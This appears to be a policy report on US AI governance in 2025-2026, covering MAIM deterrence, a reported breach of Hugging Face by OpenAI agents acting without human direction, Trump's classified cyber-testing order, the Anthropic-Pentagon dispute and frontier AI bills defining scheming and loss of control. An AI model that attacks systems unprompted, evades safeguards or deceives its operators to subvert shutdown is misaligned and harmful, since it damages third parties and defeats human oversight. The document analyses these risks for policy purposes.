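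Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence would bring these dangers, and that MAIM would reduce them through inspections. MIRI had already pointed out that this is circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to threaten but gets inspections only by threatening. The reply seems to attribute the problem to races in general without resolving the circularity, at least for the early years before any agreement exists.

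Sabotage is also a weaker deterrent when the prize is larger. Suppose a government values success at 100 and the loss of its project at 10, and sabotage works with probability *q*. The attempt is then worth 100(1 − *q*) − 10*q*, which stays positive until *q* passes about 0.91. If success is worth 1,000, sabotage has to work about 99% of the time to deter it. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raised a more basic difficulty, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the research organisation RAND. A state loses its programme whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged. On that reckoning, any chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile.

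MIRI doubts that sabotage would work nearly so often. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached, and a developer whose training run is corrupted can restore an earlier copy of the model. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly concludes that deterrence would slow AI rather than halt it. It also warns that if laboratories became very hard to sabotage by other means, only the threat of ballistic attack would remain.

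Hendrycks and Khoja say that delay is useful in itself. A state that expects sabotage has to spend money on protection, and it may choose less risky methods than recursive self-improvement. MIRI also acknowledges that leaders who dislike gambling might stop even when the expected payoff favors continuing. These are reasons to expect some restraint, though much less than nuclear weapons have produced.

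Mueller and Mazarr, who co-wrote the RAND commentary, have also looked for ways to achieve stability without threats of attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the United States more resilient, so that a rival's breakthrough would be less frightening. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and assurance along with resilience. MIRI would keep deterrence but draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large amounts of computing power, both of which outsiders can see.

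MAIM has a drawback for advocates who want Republicans to worry about loss of control. Under MAIM, a rival's success is enough to justify sabotage, so an official can support the strategy without believing that loss of control is a danger. The strategy also conflicts with ordinary security advice. Hendrycks and Khoja warn states against protecting their AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, while Anthropic and others had asked Washington to help protect laboratories from theft.

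### Hearings, conservative readers and a $15 million campaign

Supporters promoted *Superintelligence Strategy* in Washington as a way to secure American leadership. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of Hendrycks's organisation, quoted its representative Krovi urging policymakers to adopt the strategy "to ensure U.S. leadership". He summarised it as deterrence, nonproliferation and competition, terms that are familiar to defence officials but don't refer to loss of control. The Washington Examiner presented the idea to conservative readers in a column, *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, which attributed it to Schmidt and focused on the Cold War acronym. Schmidt was a useful messenger because a former head of Google was hard to portray as an enemy of the industry.

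The argument spread unevenly in Congress. A House Oversight subcommittee held a general hearing on AI, *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025), on 17 September 2025. Twelve days later Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which explicitly covers loss of control. At the April 2026 roundtable, though, lawmakers had different fears about AI. McGuire worried about disobedient weapons, a Democrat about government data in chatbots, and a Republican about fake pornographic images.

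The most direct attempt to persuade Republicans began on 17 July 2026. *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported that the group wanted to increase support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives. The term "safeguards" avoids the unpopular word "safety" and doesn't mention an enemy. Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, founded the Public First network with Brad Carson, the former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, so the project had a conservative to speak for it.

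It was also vulnerable because of its funding. Anthropic backs Public First, and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". A conservative who believed Sacks could discount the messages because Anthropic had helped to pay for them. Public First had already been fighting Leading the Future, a rival network with backers from OpenAI. KSL's *The national AI policy showdown is being decided in Utah's backyard* (2026) put the two networks' spending on Utah's congressional primaries at more than $1.3 million by June. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted over $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors, including Anthropic's, to political groups before the midterm elections, so the $15 million for conservatives was modest by comparison.

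The project's effect is almost impossible to isolate because Hugging Face reported the breach on 16 July, the day before the announcement, and OpenAI admitted its part on 21 July.

### Hawley's inquiry

On 10 September 2026 Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation into OpenAI. In a letter to Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, he asked 16 questions to be answered by 1 October, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He called it "reckless" that the company had not acted more drastically once its researchers knew that the agents had gone rogue. He also complained that OpenAI had redacted important details from its report and that outside investigators had seen too little.

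Hawley mentioned existential risk explicitly. CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* quotes him as writing that he would examine the hacking "along with growing allegations of the existential risk of new AI products". As evidence he cited three Anthropic researchers who had said that week that there was a greater than 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade. He then asked what would happen if agents broke into banks, utilities or critical infrastructure, and asked Altman, "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?"

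This differs from what the advocates had prepared. None of the passages quoted by Axios and CyberScoop concerns China or deterrence. Hawley combined the intruder argument with a complaint about a powerful company that had withheld information. His subcommittee's subject, disaster management, may have helped, because officials in that branch of security prepare for floods and chemical spills whether or not anyone meant to cause them.

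### What entered the official texts

The risks advocates had emphasised did not appear equally in what officials wrote.

| Text | Cyber risks | Biological risks | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's mission, June 2025 | Named | Named | Absent |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Named | Named | A subject for research, but not among the threats to test for |
| Trump's order on AI security, June 2026 | The subject of the classified tests | Outside those tests | Outside those tests |
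| Hawley's letter, September 2026 | Attacks on banks, utilities and infrastructure | Absent from the quoted passages | The main subject |

Cyber risks appear in all four texts, and biological risks and loss of control appear in two each. Hawley's letter, the only text written after the breach, is also the only one that treats loss of control as a danger in its own right. The three executive branch texts concern what people might do with a model, or what a model might fail to do for its owner.

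### Whether the incidents persuaded where the wording had not

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, told Kahn and Forlini that the breach was a wake-up call about loss of control, because no human was directing the models, nobody had intended the attack and it did real harm. Advocates, who had relied on hypothetical examples for years, could now cite a real one.

By the time of the OpenAI disclosure, however, fear of hackers had already done more to move the administration to act than any restatement of loss of control. In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities, and the heads of the National Security Agency and the CIA voiced grave concerns about what such models could do. Trump signed his order on classified testing in June, a month before the disclosure.

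Because the July incident was a cyberattack, officials could put it in the same category. Republican congressman Andy Ogles of Tennessee and Democrat Delia Ramirez asked OpenAI for a briefing on how its models had got around safeguards and why nobody had noticed sooner. They wrote that "safety, security, and innovation must coexist", according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*. Their questions are good, but a company could answer them all by describing a stronger test environment.

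Hawley went further, but he did so seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure and two days after Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, publicly resigned. Coxon had written that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. WGAU's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026), an Associated Press report, links the senators' interest to both the breach and the resignation. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) reports that Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Michigan, credited a warning from Anthropic's chief executive when he said that "we must slow down development". So for two of the Republicans who moved furthest, insiders' warnings seem to have mattered at least as much as the incident. The incident probably gave those warnings more weight, but they came too close together to separate their effects.

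On 13 September Trump dismissed the new warnings, blaming them on "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen", and said that "whoever wins AI wins". Sacks and Johnson argued that if the leading companies think development is going too fast, they can slow down without a law. No incident could refute this argument, because someone could accept every claim about loss of control and still make it. To answer it, advocates would also have to show that no company can safely slow down alone.

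The breach also led to an argument for fewer restrictions. Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, to analyse the attack because leading American models kept refusing requests that looked like hacking. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that defenders need open models without such limits. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University said that American policy should support open models that can compete with Chinese ones. Within a day of OpenAI's admission, some of the discussion about an American system escaping its makers' control had returned to keeping up with China.

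## What the security argument obtained in the 2026 executive order

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order that let federal agencies test the most capable American AI models before anyone else outside the companies could use them. The order came six weeks before Hugging Face reported the break-in by OpenAI's models. Advocates of testing had wanted early access for years. Trump had revoked Biden's reporting requirement for AI companies on his first day back in office, and he changed course only because of the danger of hacking.

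### From Mythos to the signing

Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Mythos was very good at finding flaws in software. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) explains that a bank or hospital can use that ability to find and repair holes in its own systems, while a criminal can use it to freeze payments or shut the hospital down. The damage depends partly on who gets the model first, because defenders who have it some weeks before attackers can fix many of the holes that attackers would have found.

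To give defenders that head start, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates federal policy on cyberattacks, met with technology companies and trade groups in late April. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported a plan that would have required the Pentagon to test any model that federal, state or local governments use. The draft order that came out of these discussions covered more than government purchases, inviting the developers of any sufficiently powerful model to give the government access for up to 90 days before release.

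Trump was due to sign the draft on 21 May but called it off. He told reporters that America was ahead of China and everybody else, that he did not want anything to endanger that lead, and that the order "could have been a blocker". According to Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, technology executives and some of his advisers thought 90 days was too long. David Sacks had left his post as the White House's AI adviser in March, but the Brennan Center cites media reports that he was instrumental in the delay.

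The worry about China had some basis. The British institute later estimated that recent Chinese open models were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking tasks. Holding a model back for 90 days would use up two fifths to three quarters of that lead, and 30 days a seventh to a quarter. But these figures only measure the lead in products that customers can buy. A company can keep training its next model while officials test the last one, so delaying a release need not slow its research.

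Officials did not drop the draft after the signing was cancelled on 21 May. A list of documents that the government later filed in a lawsuit includes a version dated 24 May. Trump signed the order on 2 June. The argument about competition with China had shortened the testing window by two thirds, to 30 days, but Cybersecurity Dive found no other significant difference from the earlier text. Sacks withdrew his opposition.

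### How the order works

In the third section of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to write classified tests of "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set a threshold. The director of the NSA decides which models are above the threshold, and these are called "covered frontier models". The Commerce Department, which houses the American testing institute, only has to be consulted.

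A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is likely to count. If it does, the developer may give it to the government for up to 30 days, and then work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will get it early. These partners are meant to include operators of critical infrastructure, so that they can look for vulnerabilities in their own systems.

The 30 days run until the developer's planned release to the trusted partners, though many news reports describe them as the wait before public release. The public would wait for the government's 30 days plus however long the partners have the model to themselves, and Trump set no limit on that second period.

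Other sections of the order required the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and infrastructure operators could coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. CISA had to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools to protect themselves, and prosecutors had to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers.

The order does not use the word "safety". Trump's stated aim was to get "the best and most secure technology" to users quickly. A White House fact sheet issued the same day, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, instead says "the best and safest tech", so someone on the staff apparently still considered the two words interchangeable.

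### How voluntary it is

Trump ruled out using the scheme to create any compulsory licence for new models. He may have had little choice. Just Security, a law and policy site, pointed out that he would have needed a statute, that the order cites none, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt without one. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a note for the law firm Skadden, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warned that a company that declined to take part might be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or being chosen as a trusted partner.

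A much stronger incentive appeared on 12 June, ten days after the signing, when the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to make Anthropic cut off every foreign national from Mythos 5 and from Fable 5, the public version of the same model. The Brennan Center reports that another company had apparently warned officials of a loophole in the models' restrictions on finding software flaws. The agencies had not had time to set up the classified tests. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, writes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the decision removed both models from public access.

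The next major model came from OpenAI, which introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the government had asked for this instead of the open launch he had planned. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. The Center for American Progress argues that these events together amount to a licensing system. OpenAI agreed to wait without being compelled, but it did so two weeks after seeing what had happened to its main competitor.

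If that reading is right, the security argument gave the government much more practical power over releases than the text of the order suggests. Congress did not vote on any of it. The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects to one president exercising such power in secret, without rules that a company could invoke in court.

### The unpublished framework

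Agencies had until the start of August to write a framework setting the terms on which companies would share their models. The White House said it had met the deadline but would not say what was in the framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Trump had made the tests and the threshold secret but not the framework, and policymakers expected to read it. An official told Axios that the administration had no duty to "broadcast" a document merely because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

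Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that White House staff went through the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft on 4 August. People briefed on the meetings told Axios that it applies only to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks. It does not clearly define "state of the art".

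Excluding open models is hard to justify on security grounds. A company can withdraw a closed model if it turns out to have a dangerous ability, but it cannot recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so testing before release matters more for open models. A practical reason for the exclusion is that Chinese developers, who make many of the best open models, would not volunteer theirs, but this does not explain why American open models are exempt.

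Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates over presidential powers, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. It also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) reports that officials blacked out nearly all of the 132-page first response. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished.

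The voluntary framework was still secret in November. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), an article on a small blog about AI incidents, describes a government letter of 30 October that refused to release any of 30 records, 60 pages in total. One is the seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government cited three exemptions for it, including Exemption 1, which covers classified information. In August, however, an official had defended keeping the framework secret by saying that unclassified documents need not be made public. Perhaps part of the text quotes the classified threshold, or officials classified the framework later.

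### Comparison with Biden's order

Trump's order is weaker than Biden's October 2023 order on most of the five measures of dilution and stronger on one.

| Point | Biden, October 2023 | Trump, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards covered | Weapons, cyberattacks, influence operations, self-replication, evasion of human control, discrimination | Hacking ability |
| Legal force | Duty to report, under the Defense Production Act | None in the order; export controls used separately |
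| Access to models | Companies report the results of their own tests | Officials can test the model themselves for up to 30 days |
| Publication | Public threshold; no general duty to publish results | Classified tests and threshold; unpublished framework |
| Money and staff | No budget in the order, but a new testing institute | No new money; a search for existing grants, and wider hiring schemes |

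The security argument brought the NSA and the president's authority behind direct government access to models, which the safety argument had not done. Under Biden's reporting duty, officials learned which tests a company had chosen to run and what it said it had found. Trump's scheme lets them examine the model themselves in classified settings, where they can use knowledge that no company has. The American institute already had this kind of access by agreement with companies.

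The thresholds also measure different things. Biden's counted computing operations, so any company could work out whether it was covered, but the count is a poor guide to danger because a small model trained for hacking may be more dangerous than a large one without that training. Trump's agencies measure the dangerous ability itself, which is a better test, but a developer cannot see the threshold and has to ask the NSA.

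Biden's safety order and Trump's security order had the same legal weakness, and their opponents noticed it. Two weeks after Biden signed his, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a free-market group, requested records of the legal authority for the reporting duty, according to the group's complaint, AFPF (2024). Protect Democracy, from the other side of politics, asked the Trump administration much the same question in 2026. Both orders depended on a president's willingness to use his powers, and Biden's reporting duty lasted less than 15 months.

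### Loss of control and other hazards outside the order

The classified tests do not cover biological or chemical weapons, although the American institute can still examine those under its own agreements. The order also does not address unreliable medical advice, discrimination, a company's failure to protect its model weights, or, most seriously, loss of control.

Hacking tests provide some evidence about loss of control. A model that cannot break into computers is less likely to escape from its makers, so a low score is mildly reassuring. But these tests only measure what a model can do when asked, so an obedient model and a disobedient one could get the same score. To judge the risk of losing control, testers have to find out whether a model will attack without being asked or hide its actions from the people monitoring it.

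The order also leaves out models that companies run internally, a gap Peter Wallich saw in most AI regulation. Companies share a model with the government when they prepare to release it, so a developer could run a dangerous system inside its own laboratories for a year without starting Trump's 30-day period.

The criminal section is also written for human culprits. Trump told prosecutors to pursue anyone who "utilizes AI" to break into a computer, including people who employ AI agents to do it. The main federal hacking law requires that a person intended the access or knew it was unauthorised. In July 2026 the models attacked without anyone directing them to, so a prosecutor would have had difficulty finding a defendant. Advocates had tried to describe this kind of case in the language of intruders and insiders, but the order signed six weeks earlier, the strongest security measure they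 had, did not fit it.

### The critics, and the replies to them

Critics doubt that the agencies can do the work. The Brennan Center says the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third, forced out nearly all its senior career officials and proposed cutting its budget by another $700 million. Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, called the Treasury's leading role in the clearinghouse "deeply concerning" because neither AI nor cybersecurity is one of its main areas of expertise. According to PYMNTS, Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the government had not hired the experts it needed and was running an "almost vibes-based system".

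These criticisms are strongest against the clearinghouse and the help for hospitals and banks, which depend on CISA and the Treasury. They apply less to the classified tests. The NSA lost leaders in a political purge in 2025, but it escaped the steepest cuts, and breaking into computers is one of its main jobs.

A more serious weakness is that nobody checks the NSA. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that outsiders cannot catch an error because the NSA helps to set the threshold and then decides which models exceed it. The federation suggests that research centres the government already funds, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, should assess the standards, and that NIST should publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The agencies would still make the final decision. The assessments would take time and money,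 but the centres already have secure buildings and do not depend on AI companies for income.

People who usually disagree about regulation object to the framework's secrecy. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) complained that outsiders would not learn the criteria, which companies were taking part, or the reasons for any decision. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition of left and right wanted the framework published, and that the White House had largely left developers of open models out of the preview. Vance had warned in Paris that large companies would shape safety rules to suit themselves. Under this security rule, three of the largest commented on a draft that their smaller competitors could not see.

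Foreign governments also lack information. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) could not establish whether any of them might qualify as trusted partners. The British institute's work depends on seeing American models before release. If it does not qualify, it may have to wait until the NSA and the chosen companies have finished.

Defenders answer that the scheme is a partnership. The fact sheet contrasts it with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach" and says that the administration does not pick winners and losers. The second claim is hard to reconcile with an order that lets officials help choose who gets a powerful model first. Industry groups welcomed the voluntary approach in June. Victoria Espinel of the Business Software Alliance praised the process as "structured and transparent" two months before the White House decided not to publish the terms.

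A narrow scheme is easier to run than a broad one. Officials had agreed on this one within two months of the Mythos announcement, while nobody had managed to agree on one for the wider set of hazards since January 2025. Keeping the tests secret also has a real purpose, because developers could train a model to do well on questions they had seen, and an enemy could learn what American officials worry about. The British institute has kept details of its methods confidential for the first of these reasons. But these reasons only justify hiding the questions. Officials could publish the rules for taking part, the criteria for trusted partners and a summary of each result without revealing any tests.

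### A security label for a company that wanted limits

By March 2026, a month before Anthropic announced Mythos, the Pentagon had come to see the company itself as a security risk. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited the use of its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events as the court described them. In January Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, told his staff to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk, and his staff then ordered Anthropic's products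 removed within 180 days.

Hegseth relied in part on a 2018 law about the security of government purchases. Commanders understandably dislike a supplier's restrictions, because they want to know that a tool will do any lawful job they give it, much as Congressman McGuire wanted weapons that would not refuse. A customer who dislikes a contract can buy from someone else, but Hegseth's designation also stopped contractors from building Claude into the department's systems, and it applied the language of sabotage and foreign interference to a dispute over two contract terms.

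Anthropic challenged two parallel designations under different laws in separate courts. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled for the company, finding that the Pentagon had retaliated against it for public criticism and had not been responding to a credible threat, as Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reported. The judge called the government's actions "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one against Anthropic in the other case. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continued use of Claude was a national security risk.

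On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling gives the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of "hostility or bad motive". The company also says Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to reply that Congress required. CCIA, an industry association, agrees that the decision widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position, as the title of its *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) indicates.

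If Anthropic is right about the ruling, "security" has moved far from its ordinary meaning of protection against actual or possible attackers, because the Pentagon can now apply the word to an American company that refused to drop two safeguards. Advocates who chose security language for its force could not control who else used it. The two uses also overlap awkwardly, because the NSA, which judges whether Anthropic's models need early testing, is part of the department that applied the label to the company.

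The full court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably take the case. He based this on only three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the president's side. Until the court acts, the appeals ruling and the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under the 2018 law remain in force.

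## How bills use the words safety, security and leadership

Neither Biden's order nor Trump's created a duty that could outlast a president, which takes a statute. By December 2026 California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on frontier models, and Congress had not. Legislators choose among the same words as officials and advocates, but the choice matters in some parts of a bill and hardly at all in others.

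### The title and the rest of the bill

A bill in Congress usually has a short title, which its sponsors choose for colleagues, reporters and voters, and an official title, which describes the bill's purpose in a line or two. Many bills then give findings, which are statements of fact or concern. Findings impose no obligations, though a judge may consult them when a later clause is unclear. The definitions set out which companies, models and hazards the bill covers, and the duties and penalties follow. Nearly everything that matters legally to a company is in the definitions and the sections after them.

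A bill's short title can be chosen purely to promote it. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, called her draft *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos Across American Industry Act*, and the initials of the main words spell "TRUMP AMERICA AI".

A more serious example is the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, introduced it on 19 December 2024, after Trump had won the election and nearly eight weeks before Vance spoke in Paris. Its official title is "To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce". The bill uses the word "dominance" only in its short title. The closest Romney came to it was a statement that American industry should be able to keep "an advantage over foreign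 adversaries".

The Safety Review Office would have been led by an Under Secretary for Artificial Intelligence Safety with experience in national security. Before releasing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order, a developer would have had to run the office's tests and submit the results. The office could then have spent up to 90 days on a review and forbidden the release. A company that asked for a second review and then appealed to the Commerce Secretary might have waited about nine months. Romney proposed this compulsory review under the heading of American dominance, whereas Trump objected to even a voluntary 90-day review in May 2026.

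### Five federal proposals compared

Four other federal proposals show how loosely titles match contents. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. That month, Republican Michael Baumgartner of Washington state introduced the U.S. House's *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025). In July 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan led six members in introducing the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), whose initials stand for Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting. In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune and fellow Republican Ted Cruz were negotiating a plan with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They had not published a text by mid-September, so the known details come from aides and lobbyists.

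| Proposal | Hazards | Effect on companies | Enforcement | Sponsors | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber | Test before release, report results, protect weights | Power to block release; fines up to $1 million a day; up to 10 years in prison | 2 Republicans, 2 Democrats, 1 independent | Lapsed in January 2025 |
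| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Loss of control, scheming, weapons, infrastructure, civil liberties, competition, jobs | Join classified tests; hand over code, data and weights on request | No release without taking part; fines of at least $1 million a day | 1 Republican, 1 Democrat | In committee; sponsors sought a vote in September 2026 |
| AI Leadership and Uniformity Act | Not its subject | Temporary relief from some state AI laws | Override of state law | Introduced by a Republican | In committee; last action December 2025 |
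| FRONTIER Act | Catastrophic harm to people or property | Disclose plans, report incidents; outside checks on the largest | Emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model | 3 Republicans, 3 Democrats | In House committee, September 2026 |
| Thune–Klobuchar plan | Catastrophic risks | Duty of care in design | Power to block release, with appeal to federal court | 2 Republican negotiators, 1 Democrat | Talks stalled, September 2026 |

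Romney's bill has strong enforcement but covers few hazards. Its office could have required tests only for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. The bill's definition of red-teaming closely follows the one in Biden's order, including "harmful outputs" and "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors", but it leaves out discriminatory outputs and limits the rest to the same five risks. The office could have considered an AI system that tried to escape its makers only as a possible cyberattack or as a topic for its study of unforeseen risks every two years. The bill kept the word "safety" for its office but adopted the hazards that security officials later preferred.

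Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, as printed by Congress, would require the Energy Department to test for "adverse AI incidents". These include a loss of control and "scheming behavior", in which a system deceives its operators by hiding its abilities or trying to subvert a shutdown. They also include a significant erosion of civil liberties, competition or healthy labour markets. This list is much wider than the one Lutnick gave the American testing institute. The department would also have to advise Congress on preventing or managing superintelligence, with nationalisation among the options.

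But the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would not let anyone block a model's release because the model is dangerous. Its ban on release applies only to a developer that refuses to join the programme or to hand over what the department requests. A company could take part, get terrible results and still release the model. That may be deliberate, since the bill's stated purpose is to give Congress evidence for later rules and the programme would end after seven years. Still, an advocate who wants testers to look for loss of control and companies to fix what they find would get only one of the two from each bill.

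The definition of loss of control is also too broad. It covers any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming", which would include both a chatbot that writes four paragraphs when its operator asked for three and a model that disables its own off switch. If testers applied the definition literally, nearly every system would probably have an incident, and the department would have to create its own severity scale before the results would be useful to Congress.

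The same bill has been described in several ways. Its title refers to risk. Senator Hawley's office's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025) used one of Trump's slogans in the headline and then described the programme as "tracking AI safety concerns". In his quoted remarks, Hawley attacked Big Tech. These descriptions don't change what companies would have to do, but they show how a sponsor can appeal to several audiences without changing the bill's text.

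### Where "safety" survives in the definitions

Obernolte and Trahan left the words safety, security and leadership out of the FRONTIER Act's title. According to PolicyRisk's summary, *FRONTIER Act*, the bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion in property damage. Licensed "independent verification organizations" would keep assessing whether the largest developers were controlling such risks, according to BillTrack50, a bill-tracking service. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model by emergency order if the danger was imminent.

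The word "safety" comes back in the bill's definition of a "critical safety incident", which developers must report. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on an AI risk forum, lists the definition's four triggers. Three of them require no harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights, a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls (other than in a test designed to provoke this), and loss of control. The post's author, who isn't a lawyer, concludes that if a model broke out of its test environment, the developer would have to report it to the federal government within 72 hours. On that reading, the bill would have covered what OpenAI's models did in July 2026. Obernolte introduced the bill two days after OpenAI admitted its part, though he had developed it from an earlier draft.

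California's law, SB 53, is narrower on this point, although safety advocates celebrate it. Its critical safety incidents include a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, so that clause would not cover a model that escaped and hurt nobody. This difference isn't apparent from the titles, neither of which contains the word "safety".

"Security" can also narrow a bill's subject. ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems* describes the Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act, which Senators Todd Young (R-Indiana) and Mark Kelly (D-Arizona) introduced. It would direct the NSA to find weaknesses in leading AI systems and issue guidance against foreign theft, sabotage and espionage. The title is accurate, but the duties fall on the NSA, and the bill protects AI developers from spies rather than the public from the developers'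 systems. Advocates can have good reasons to support it, but they should not count it as a testing law.

The Senate plan is harder to classify. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) summarises a Reuters report that companies would owe a "duty of care" to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. A duty of care lets a company choose its own precautions, so it does not go out of date as a list of required tests might, but nobody knows exactly what it requires until an official or judge applies it. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that senators were considering letting the Commerce Secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps, which would reduce the uncertainty before an accident.

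Reporters called these "AI safety" talks. Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote on X that they concerned catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. If the bill's definitions used his description, a bill widely called a safety bill might not cover loss of control.

### Leadership as a case against state law

Baumgartner's bill uses "leadership" differently. Its official title describes a national framework "to sustain American leadership", a corresponding federal plan, and a temporary moratorium on certain state laws that restrict AI models. The title mentions no hazard that companies must prevent. Congress Docket's *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025) lists a referral to twelve committees in December 2025 as the bill's last action.

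Supporters of such bills argue that a company selling one model across the country can't easily obey 50 sets of rules. A Senate Commerce Committee document adds that no single state should set AI rules for everybody, and warns that without action by Congress, America could cede "its dominance in the global AI race to China". The White House took the same position in a four-page outline, according to *White House Delivers AI Roadmap, Urges Congress to Preempt State Rules*. The complaint about conflicting rules has some force, especially for small firms, but it is weaker against the frontier laws, which cover only the largest developers and have requirements similar to one another.

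The FRONTIER Act would replace new state duties on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting with federal ones, while leaving states their powers over consumer protection and children. A moratorium with a plan to follow would instead block state laws before federal rules were in place. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* reports that Obernolte argued for the bill both as protection from catastrophic risk and as a way for America to remain the global leader in AI.

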